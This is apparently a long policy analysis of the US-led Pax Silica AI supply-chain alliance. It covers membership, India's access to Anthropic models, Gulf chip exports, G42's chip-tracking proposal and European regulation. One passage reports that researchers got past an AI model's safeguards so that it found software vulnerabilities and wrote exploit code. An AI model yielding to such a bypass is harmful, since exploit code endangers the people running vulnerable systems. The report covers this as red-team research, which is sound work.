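Italy joined on 31 July, raising the total from 24 members to 25. This fits ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank that counts 25 members by August. Bean's figure of 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan covers the same 25 members, with Taiwan as an addition because it never signed the Declaration itself. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* gives the correct June total, the EU and 23 countries, but wrongly includes Italy, which Helberg had described that week only as likely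 to join soon.

Some later lists of members include Paraguay and Portugal and date their signatures to 26 June. That date is doubtful because neither country is among the ten new members announced that week, and adding them would have brought the June total to 26. The compilers may have confused the two texts, as people did with Estonia, or the countries may have joined later in the year.

Before the summit, Brussels Report expected a joint statement from "more than 20 countries", the phrase Landau also used on the day. If that was a fair estimate at the time, a good number of governments agreed to sign only in the last few days. ITIF still gave the number of signatories as 35 in August, so the statement had gained none since June, while Pax Silica had gained a member. The statement has no procedure for adding signatures later.

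Middle East AI News reported that Pax Silica had 35 members and that "all members" had signed the AI statement. The article counted every signatory as a member, so it is not evidence that all 24 actual members signed. Deccan Chronicle wrote more vaguely that 35 countries had joined "a United States-led initiative". The mistake is understandable because the governments signed the AI statement at a summit named after Pax Silica. But it exaggerates American success, because Pax Silica's members had agreed to cooperate on investment security and unfair trade, and at least 11 of the 35 signatories had not.

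### What the group supplies

Together, the seven confirmed signatories have a large share of the money and expertise in AI, but only part of the physical supply chain. American companies design most of the leading AI chips and build many of the strongest models. Japan makes the machinery, chemicals and wafers used in chip-making. India has a very large number of engineers and software users. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have cheap energy and large state investment funds. Estonia and Bahrain have small economies, so their signatures matter more as political support.

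Three of the most important countries in the semiconductor supply chain are Pax Silica members, but it is unconfirmed whether they signed the AI statement. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI processors need, and Singapore produces older types of chip in large volumes. If these three didn't sign, the statement's promise to develop "trusted semiconductor ecosystems" would depend mainly on the United States and Japan.

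The members also include some of the world's biggest mining countries. Australia and Chile are leading producers of lithium, and Chile mines more copper than any other country. The Philippines is a major source of nickel. Kazakhstan, which also belongs to the Chinese-led WAICO, is the largest producer of uranium. However, if Chilean and Australian mines send their output to China for refining, a chip factory in Japan remains almost as dependent on China as before. To change this, the group would need refineries, enough cheap power to run them, and buyers willing to pay more than the Chinese price.

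Power might come from members such as Norway, with its hydroelectric dams, and Qatar, one of the largest exporters of natural gas. For capital, Bean points to a proposed Pax Silica fund that would combine money from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati state investor Mubadala. Bean adds that the fund needs a few early successes. Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke model, in which Washington makes a separate agreement with each partner and draws on what that partner does best. This suits a varied group because Chile and Estonia don't have to agree on a common project, but it also makes the partners depend on Washington to connect them.

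Taiwan is the largest gap among the signatories. Its factories make most of the world's advanced processors, including those that Nvidia designs. Helberg's claim that Pax Silica had about 76% of the world's chip-making capacity is hard to support without counting Taiwan. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* states that there is no AI without these chips. The gap is smaller in practice because the January pact already ties Taiwan to the same principles. A State Department spokesperson also praised Taiwan's "key role in fueling the AI revolution" during the summit, according to Focus Taiwan.

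### Notable absences

Canada, Mexico and France had not joined Pax Silica by August. Any of them could still have signed the AI statement, because at least nine signatories from outside Pax Silica are unconfirmed.

Canada is the most surprising absence from Pax Silica. It took part in the first summit as a guest and has nickel, uranium and plenty of hydroelectric power. Soon after the launch, ORF America called the choice of partners "a bit haphazard" and listed Canada, Taiwan, the EU and India as worrying omissions. India and the EU have since joined, and Taiwan has its own pact, leaving only Canada from that list. Bean reports that critics still object to the exclusion of Canada and Mexico.

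Mexico's factories assemble many of the servers that American data centres buy, so AI hardware often crosses the Mexican border just before it reaches the customer. Both countries already trade with the United States under a binding agreement, so officials on all sides may see less need for a non-binding one. But that agreement predates the AI boom and was not written for the supply chain that Helberg describes.

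France's absence is easier to explain. The EU joined Pax Silica as a body, and by the end of June Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden had also joined individually, but France had not. French governments have long argued for digital sovereignty, the idea that a country or region should control its own technology. Helberg attacked this idea in the week of the summit. According to Brussels Report, he offered "innovation sovereignty" instead and argued that digital sovereignty leads countries to spend money duplicating what others have already built. A French minister could support joint work on minerals without wanting to endorse that argument.

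There were also no African members at the end of June, although the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. Indonesia, the largest nickel producer, had not joined either. Both countries have extensive Chinese investment in their mines and refineries, so joining an American supply-chain group would be harder for them than it was for Chile or Australia.

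## India: an earlier agreement and access to American models

India was also missing from Pax Silica at its launch in December 2025, when it neither signed nor took part. Some observers feared it had lost the chance to help shape semiconductor supply chains, according to Bhandari's *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Carnegie India. In January, US ambassador Sergio Gor said that Washington would invite India to join. India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 20 February, the last day of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, with Vaishnaw and Kratsios as witnesses. The same day, the two governments also issued the Joint Statement on the US–India AI Opportunity Partnership. Much of its wording reappeared four months later in Washington's AI Opportunity Statement.

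### What each side wanted

Both governments needed to repair a damaged relationship. Mohan (2026) argues in *India and the United States* that the two February texts helped renew technology ties after the turbulence of 2025. Roy (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, linked India's accession to recent trade concessions. The interim trade deal also affects supply chains. In it, the two countries say they "will" set rules of origin, while other American deals mention only a right to do so. These rules determine which country a product is treated as coming from. They can stop Chinese goods from entering the United States as Indian ones, and Bhandari expects them to help India's reputation as a trustworthy partner.

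India also wanted chips. Before Washington rescinded it, the AI Diffusion Rule had placed India in a second tier of countries that needed a licence for advanced chips. India still trains and runs its models on processors from Nvidia and Google. The foreign ministry called the February signing a milestone and mentioned "trusted compute" among the shared commitments, according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026). An expert quoted in Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026) thought membership would also let Delhi help shape the global AI order.

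Washington wanted a large customer that might otherwise buy Chinese technology. According to the full version of Mohan's brief, from the Singapore institute ISAS (2026), India's engineers, data and market make it indispensable to the United States. The US had set up a federal programme in July 2025 to export American AI. In New Delhi, Kratsios said the Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in its export packages, according to the White House. He defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" to benefit one's people, and urged governments to seek strategic autonomy without trying to make everything themselves. In India, strategic autonomy usually means keeping the freedom to act without depending on any one great power.

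### The February text as a model

The February text, which Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) printed in full, has the same structure as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* of June. Both have a preamble about the "physical backbone" of AI, a heading about embracing AI opportunity, three priorities in the same order and a closing paragraph about "a new era". They also share several phrases, including "supply chains of tomorrow", "cross-border venture capital flows" and "architects of the future".

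| Subject | February 2026: India and the United States | June 2026: 35 governments |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for AI | Trusted collaboration, economic security and "free enterprise" | Trusted collaboration, economic security, "innovation, and fair competition" |
| Regulation | "pledge to adopt and mainstream" rules that advance innovation | "support the adoption of" such policies |
| Who should be able to use AI freely | "builders, coders, creators, startups" | "builders, startups, workers, citizens, communities" |
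| Supply chains | Cooperation "under the Pax Silica framework" | Cooperation, with no mention of Pax Silica |
| Joint exports | Nothing | "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" |
| Compute | "cooperate on development and access to compute and processors for AI" | "expand access to AI compute" |
| Models | Innovation in AI models | Innovation in "trusted" models, open and closed |
| Shared values | Freedom, openness and the rule of law | Entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law |

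The February text overlaps so much with the June statement that it was almost certainly the model for it. The State Department might have based both on an older draft of its own, but India would still have been the first of the two partner governments outside Washington to accept the wording.

Most of the changes made the text easier for a larger group to sign. In February the two governments wanted to leave behind "the paralysis of fear" and be "unapologetically friendly" to entrepreneurs. They wrote that a significant risk to the free world was "not the advancement of AI, but the failure to lead it". The June text dropped this language and the references to democracies. It also dropped the reference to Pax Silica, so governments outside that framework could sign. It added references to workers, citizens and communities, which may have been meant for governments that worry about AI's effects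 on jobs, though no drafter has explained the addition.

The June statement is slightly stronger on compute than India's February agreement with the United States, because its signatories intended to "expand" access rather than "cooperate" on it. However, it no longer mentions processors, which India needs most from American suppliers. India had already accepted the stricter language on regulation in February, so signing in June added little to its obligations beyond the idea of joint exports.

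### The June cutoff

India signed the June statement while its companies and agencies were blocked from using two of the most capable American models, both developed by Anthropic. In April, Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing, a programme to help selected organisations find and repair flaws in critical software. Indian agencies and private firms had obtained its Mythos model through the programme, according to Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 6 June.

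Three days later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

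The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim.

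*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, calls the step unprecedented. The department had long held that letting a foreigner use software over the internet, without providing the technology or source code, is not an export, but it now treated remote access to a model as one. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries of concern such as China and Russia, yet it required a licence for foreigners from every country, so India's membership of Pax Silica made no difference.

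The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered organisations on a list attached to the letter, and that controls remained for everyone else. Anthropic described the organisations it could now serve as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. The State Department's statement, published the same day, referred repeatedly to trust, but the Commerce Department's "trusted partners" for this model were American organisations and India was still waiting for access.

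The department lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then, Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refused more harmless requests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 did not return to foreign partners at that point.

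The episode may have been about Anthropic, with which the Trump administration had been quarrelling since at least February, and have had little to do with foreign partners. Even so, a partner that switched to another American supplier could still have to wait, because another American developer also released new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request.

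### What Washington told India

S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, led the Indian delegation to the Washington summit. He raised the cutoff there on 25 June, the day the governments signed the statement. He told the news agency ANI, in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), that India could not build a technology into its public services if it might disappear overnight, and that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs." He said American officials had explained their concerns and how they would ensure that access "will not be an issue" for trusted partners.

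Krishnan went further in an interview with the South China Morning Post, saying that US officials had mentioned that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*). He added, "I think that was an assurance." He also said that Washington was considering an internal review of models before their release.

Krishnan said India had received an assurance, but it was a weak one. He was describing a remark in a meeting, and his "I think" suggests that he was interpreting it. The promise applies only "once" Washington has provided access, so it would not oblige the United States to release a new model to India. He also did not say which department had made the promise. A promise from the State Department would offer limited comfort, because the Commerce Department had issued the June order.

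Helberg's public answer was more cautious. In ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), he called the talks "very sensitive national security discussions" and said the United States intended to continue "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models. He wanted the models to be safe for both countries' critical infrastructure. That is a reason to release them slowly, but he didn't publicly promise to keep them available afterwards. The State Department told The National that dominance and protection were compatible, which also didn't answer India's question.

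### Access after the controls ended

India regained access to Fable 5 at the same time as other countries, so signing the statement in June brought it no visible advantage. Mythos 5 took much longer. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for international Glasswing partners. On 3 July Krishnan told an industry conference that India was negotiating with Washington to join the programme, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the earlier report that Indian agencies already had access. Perhaps only a few organisations had been admitted, or the agencies had since lost access.

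India started testing its critical systems with other models while it waited. CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, set up an isolated test environment for the work. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported on 13 July that the substitutes had 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. Ten days earlier, Krishnan had made the narrower claim that existing models could handle 60–70% of the testing exercise. That does not mean they were 60–70% as capable, since the rest of the exercise might well include the hardest flaws to find.

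IANS also described US export restrictions as a remaining hurdle. The formal controls had ended two weeks before, but Anthropic was still working with the government to decide which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. By early November, after months of negotiation, one agency, CERT-In, had obtained access to Mythos for controlled tests using limited data in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. Officials expected to widen the tests if the first ones proved useful.

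Google's and Microsoft's investments in India are poor evidence that the country's signatures brought the promised expansion of compute, because both companies announced their plans in late 2025, before India signed either text. *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, by Jaishankar and Bean, reports that Google has started building a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam and that Microsoft is investing $17.5 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure over four years.

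More data centres in India would not have prevented the June cutoff either. According to Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, Anthropic serves Indian customers from Amazon's data centres inside the country. The order applied to users by nationality, wherever they were, and Anthropic switched the models off everywhere. Local servers can keep data in India, but an American developer can still withdraw a closed model that runs on them.

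### The argument for autonomy

When India joined Pax Silica in February, one headline was *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration, Rejects "Weaponised Dependency"* (2026). Weaponised dependency means pressuring a country by exploiting its reliance on a supplier. The obvious example at the time was China's control of rare earths. After June, Indian officials also had to consider their dependence on American models, even though Washington cited security as its reason and nobody had tried to extract a concession from India.

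Bhandari had anticipated this problem in March, when he wrote that Washington should avoid coercing countries into adopting its technology, or at least assure them that it would not arbitrarily cut off their access. He expected India to hedge against a crippling dependence on the United States. If India excluded Chinese suppliers from its AI systems, he thought it would do so by its own decision, as it had with Huawei in telecoms, and not at Washington's request.

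The government first responded to the cutoff by planning AI infrastructure under domestic control, Kumar reported in June in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. At the end of the month, government sources told ANI that they were supporting Indian models for strategic autonomy. An Indian model would prevent a foreign developer from switching off public services. The model would probably be less capable, though, and India would still train it on American chips.

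Hardware is the weak point in the case for autonomy. Bhandari says India is still some way from offering good alternatives in chips, servers or networking, although its firms are among the world's top ten suppliers of some data-centre equipment, such as backup power systems. Indian companies might also prefer cheap Chinese hardware to Indian products. During the shutdown, some companies and developers similarly moved to cheaper Chinese AI models. Lakshmi T reports that the startup Lindy transferred all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Users who have downloaded an open model can keep running it whatever its developer's government decides, which is an advantage over Fable 5. But a government that adopted Chinese models to escape American controls would undermine its reasons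 for joining Pax Silica.

Krishnan said in Washington that no country could build the whole AI ecosystem alone, and that India should have a much bigger role in the global supply chain. India has since continued to develop its own models while maintaining close ties with the United States, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration in November.

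## The Gulf states: three levels of commitment

Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates all signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026. Qatar and the UAE had joined Pax Silica in January, and in November they signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which ten governments agreed to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. Bahrain signed only the June statement. All three are monarchies with close military ties to Washington, so comparing them gives some idea of what each further signature adds, though Bahrain is much less wealthy than the other two.

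| Text | Bahrain | Qatar | UAE | What the signature adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Public support for pro-growth AI rules and investment |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Not signed | 12 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 | Cooperation on the whole supply chain, including investment security and unfair trade |
| San Francisco Declaration | Not signed | 15 November 2026 | 15 November 2026 | A shared description of what needs protection, and a place in the planned working groups |

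### Bahrain's single signature

Bahrain sent its ambassador, Shaikh Abdulla bin Rashid Al Khalifa, and a director general from the Prime Minister's Office to the June summit. The ambassador praised the statement for supporting international efforts to shape advanced technologies, according to Gulf Daily News. The delegation also met other governments to discuss technology cooperation, exchange expertise and attract "high-value investments". The statement suited these aims because it required little of Bahrain and associated the country with richer partners.

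Bahrain appears not to have joined Pax Silica since. Italy was the only new member in ITIF's August count, and neither Washington nor Bahrain has announced an accession since then. Middle East AI News wrote in June that Bahrain had "not yet" been formally admitted, which may hint at a pending application, but the wording is the outlet's, not an official's.

Qatar joined when its minister of state for foreign trade, Ahmed bin Mohammed Al-Sayed, signed the Pax Silica Declaration with Helberg at a ceremony in Doha, according to The Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica Pact Strengthens Qatar-U.S. Ties in Advanced Technology Sector*. The UAE followed two days later. The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026) noted that the group they were joining included Israel. Israel's membership is unlikely to explain Bahrain's absence, since Bahrain established relations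 with Israel in 2020 and Qatar joined without ever having done so.

A more likely explanation is that Bahrain has less to offer. In his January speech, published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg said Washington was looking for partners with "unique capabilities". Qatar has gas and the UAE has large state investment funds.

### Energy and capital in exchange for chips

The Gulf states have money and open land for data centres, and they can generate cheap electricity to run them. Brett McGurk, a former White House coordinator for the Middle East who now advises the network equipment company Cisco, said he did not know how to win the AI race without partners who had "massive capital, ready access to energy" and wanted to invest in the United States. The UAE Embassy's page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes him naming Bahrain alongside Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Cisco sells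 to data centres, so McGurk had a commercial interest in this view.

The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi that G42, the emirate's main AI company, is building with American firms. It will eventually have a capacity of five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026), an article by the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, says the first tenth was due to open in 2026. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Almheiri lists Anthropic and xAI among the companies the UAE is investing in, and says G42's subsidiary Core42 is tripling its data-centre capacity in America.

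The region's weakness as a site is its exposure to war. The National (2026) reported that Helberg spoke in June of "chokepoints, corridors, cables and ports" becoming the battlefield. On 17 November, two days after the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs condemned a renewed Iranian attack on Bahrain.

In return, the Gulf states want advanced American chips, which the UAE began seeking well before Pax Silica. In May 2025 the UAE signed an AI cooperation agreement with the United States. That October, Washington approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, while G42 waited for its own licences, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. In November 2025 the US government let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's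 *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

These approvals came three weeks before seven governments founded Pax Silica. Saudi Arabia, which was still not a member in August 2026, got the same number of chips as the UAE. Joining Pax Silica was therefore not a condition for buying the chips, though membership may have helped the UAE later.

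The first chips reached the UAE in May 2026, and on 10 July Washington greatly eased its chip export rules for the country. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), American suppliers can send advanced AI chips without a licence to UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies in the country, including state-owned ones, still need a licence unless they apply for and receive approval. Washington also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the investment firm MGX.

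The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. The Commerce Department seems to have wanted more than the UAE's signature on Pax Silica before it would trust the two companies indefinitely.

*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the change, cited the military partnership, including the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, this year's American campaign against Iran. It also cited the May 2025 agreement and the UAE's promise to match its spending with investment in American AI infrastructure. It did not mention Pax Silica. Qatar gained nothing from the rule, although by July it had signed the same two texts as the UAE.

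According to MENA Startup Digest's *US Scraps AI Chip Export Curbs for UAE, Supercharging G42’s Gigawatt-Scale Ambitions*, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a critic of chip exports, wrote that the rule "poses massive national security risks" and would move the largest data centres from the United States to the UAE. The promise of matching investment partly addresses the objection about moving data centres, because it would also pay for some in America. But while chips are scarce, each one installed in Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for American sites. The security objection depends largely on whether Washington can tell what happens to the chips after delivery.

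### G42's proposal for tracking chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an article from the Georgetown research centre CSET, reports an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A Chinese company could also use chips outside China over the internet, perhaps by renting them through a front company.

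G42 announced its answer on 23 February 2026. It said it intended to develop an "assurance framework" that would show where its American chips were, who controlled them and how customers used them. The system would work as follows:

1. G42 puts the chips in its Regulated Technology Environment, a secure computing area it developed under the guidance of both governments. It screens staff, limits who can enter the site or log in, records activity and keeps the regulated machines separate from others. These controls draw on the US government's standard catalogue of security measures.
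2. It verifies the location of the hardware and checks who has physical control of it.
3. It uses cryptography to track how much computing customers do and for what authorised purpose. The records go down to the level of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.
4. It combines this information in a "Common Operating Picture", a continuously updated view of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised.
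5. It sets up regular channels through which regulators can deal with the company.

The location check would help against smuggling. If someone removed a rack of chips and shipped it abroad, the system should show it missing, whereas an inspector who visits once a year might not find out for months. G42 did not explain how it would locate the chips. Researchers have proposed measuring how quickly a chip responds to a server in a known place, since a signal takes longer to travel farther.

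Remote use is harder to police because the chips stay where they should be. Hard-to-alter cryptographic records could show which account ran a particular job, but not whether the account's owner was secretly working for a Chinese laboratory. To find that out, G42 would still have to check its customers' identities, owners and sources of money.

Another weakness is that G42 would run the system that monitors itself. The company promised "verifiable" information but did not name an independent auditor. American officials would need a way to test the data themselves, such as by inspecting the machines without notice and comparing what they found with the records.

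Helberg welcomed the plan at a congressional hearing the next day, calling it "a pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis" and saying it could give American policymakers "total transparency" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). No law required this particular system, but G42 had a strong reason to volunteer because it wanted more chips and its chip approvals already depended on strict security and reporting. Helberg's claim of "total transparency" is too optimistic, because a customer can easily hide behind another company.

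### Who has adopted it

G42 is testing the system itself, and no other company or government appears to have adopted it.

In March, US and UAE officials met in Washington to discuss the UAE's access to chips. The State Department released its account of the meeting in early April, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The account, reprinted by the business site UAE Preferred, described the Regulated Technology Environment as already operational but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the Common Operating Picture. On 1 July Almheiri wrote as if the system already gave American partners continuous visibility. The UAE Embassy's page, updated after the July rule, says only that G42 "is piloting" it.

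G42 offered the design as a "replicable blueprint" for other Pax Silica countries. The Pax Silica Declaration has no rules on tracking chips, although Middle East AI News said the design was made for "Pax Silica's compliance demands". The binding demands come from the Commerce Department's licences, so a company in another member country would have little reason to pay for such a system unless the department asked for it or rewarded it.

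### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments signed the *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity* on 15 November 2026, at a Pax Silica "Founders Retreat" that Helberg convened. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. All ten had joined Pax Silica by the end of February 2026. Later members such as Germany and the Netherlands did not sign, but this does not show that they objected, because the name of the retreat suggests that Washington invited mainly early members.

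The signatories agreed on two kinds of asset to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The first is sensitive technology, which includes goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities. They are concerned that theft, illicit transfer or a purchase by a hostile actor could give someone a military advantage or undue economic leverage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that manage them. They want to prevent disruption, hostile control and data leaks. The declaration refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" supply chains, where the June statement referred to AI.

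In *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, Combs (2026) describes the declaration as an effort to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. It relies mainly on each country enforcing its own policies more strongly. For instance, if customs officers in Singapore found American chips bound for China under false papers, they would act under Singapore's law and could warn the other nine governments. The signatories did not adopt a common list of banned exports, and Radar Digital stresses that the text imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

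They also proposed five working groups:

- pro-innovation policy
- the adoption of advanced AI in key economic sectors
- supply-chain cooperation across the AI stack
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of advanced AI

Helberg had promised working groups in January, so the proposal took about ten months. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments and how the public can judge the results. The groups could recommend joint restrictions, but each government would still have to write them into its own law.

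The signatories did not name China, but they objected to economic coercion and non-market practices, two standard American complaints about Beijing. The Chinese response was hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the ten signatory governments of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The first charge is fair, since most Pax Silica members did not sign. The second is an exaggeration because the text contains no trade restrictions, though some signatories, above all the United States, already restrict sales to China under their own laws.

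### From opening markets to guarding technology

The AI Opportunity Statement is mainly about building and selling more AI, and it does not mention theft or smuggling. In San Francisco, the ten governments discussed what they should protect and from whom. Helberg had warned in June against starting from restriction, but five months later he was asking some of the same governments to enforce restrictions more firmly.

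The two positions are compatible if the restrictions apply to hostile buyers and the opportunities to trusted ones. The July rule for the UAE follows this approach by letting approved companies get chips without a licence, partly because Washington believes the country will stop the chips from reaching China. The subjects also overlap, since three of the five proposed working groups deal with innovation policy, adoption and supply chains, much as the June statement does.

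For the UAE, the November signature probably changed little in practice. The country was already discussing export controls and investment screening with American officials in March, and Helberg told Congress in February that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about deals involving China. Qatar has no comparable public record of such talks, so the declaration may require more of it. Bahrain has made no such commitment on sensitive technology in these texts and has no seat in the proposed working groups.

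## The European Union and its members: signing while regulating

Public sources confirm two European signatures on the AI Opportunity Statement, from Estonia and Italy. Estonia announced its own signature, and Decode39's *Italy joins AI Opportunity declaration at Pax Silica Summit* reports that Francesco Varricchio, the Italian foreign minister's special envoy for innovation, signed in Washington. Italy is the eighth known signatory and one of three, with Bahrain and Estonia, that signed without belonging to Pax Silica. Italy joined Pax Silica five weeks later, on 31 July.

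Both countries promised to champion "pro-growth" regulation while applying the EU's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in the world.

### Who signed which text

Any of the other European members of Pax Silica, including Germany, Greece and the EU itself, may also have signed the AI statement, but none is known to have announced it. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) mentions only the Pax Silica Declaration. It dates from 24 June, a day before the governments signed the AI statement, so the omission is weak evidence that the Netherlands didn't sign.

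The EU itself most likely did not sign the AI Opportunity Statement, though only the State Department's list can settle this. The better evidence is that the European Commission mentioned no second text when it announced on 25 June, the day of the signing, that it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU. MLex's *EU joins US-initiative to bolster AI tech supply chains* (2026) describes months of internal deliberation before that signature. AI regulation is a more sensitive subject in Brussels than supply chains, so a text on it would probably have needed its own debate.

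Sources also disagree about when the EU joined Pax Silica. Stratfor and Startmag give 23 June, while MLex gives 25 June. The later date is more likely because the Dutch government wrote on 24 June that the Commission still intended to sign.

### The AI Act beside the statement

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a company must manage its risks, document how it works, allow for human oversight and show that it meets the rules. Developers of general-purpose models also have duties, and those with the most powerful models must test them for serious dangers. The largest fines, for banned practices, reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

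Many of these duties do not apply yet. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. Transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, followed on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. This moves their main starting date from August 2026 to December 2027.

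The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, a month before Pax Silica existed, so it was probably not a concession to Washington over that initiative. Older American complaints about European technology rules may have played some part, as may complaints within Europe. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May 2025 that critics blamed the EU's fixation on rules for deterring the investment and talent its AI industry needed.

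No clause of the AI Opportunity Statement conflicts with the EU's AI Act. The signatories support policies that advance innovation and investment, and the Act requires every member state to provide a regulatory sandbox where companies can test new systems. They also want innovation in both open and closed models, and the Act exempts most open models from some of the paperwork.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* comes closest to conflicting with EU law in its aim of a regulatory environment where startups and others can "test, deploy, and scale" AI. From December 2027, a startup with a new hiring tool will have to show that the tool meets the EU's rules before selling it there, and the checks will cost money that a small company may not have. But the same sentence of the statement describes the AI as "secure and trusted". A European official could argue that checks give people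 reason to trust a product, and that one law for 27 countries is cheaper to follow than 27 different laws. The second argument is a good reason to have a single law, but it doesn't justify making that law strict.

Estonia and Italy could not repeal the Act by themselves. They can argue for lighter rules in Brussels, where they vote alongside 25 other governments, and decide how much to help small companies at home. Italy had also passed a national AI law in September 2025, nine months before Varricchio signed.

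European leaders also continued to ask for more regulation after joining Pax Silica. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that on 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models before release. They wanted qualified outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks, and they asked UN members to consider a new international body that could verify compliance. Friedrich Merz of Germany, Ursula von der Leyen of the Commission and the prime ministers of Norway and the Netherlands all signed, less than five months after their governments or institutions joined Pax Silica.

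The United States, Japan and India, all signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, did not sign the September call. France and the United Kingdom did not sign it either, so Europe was not united.

### The debate about autonomy

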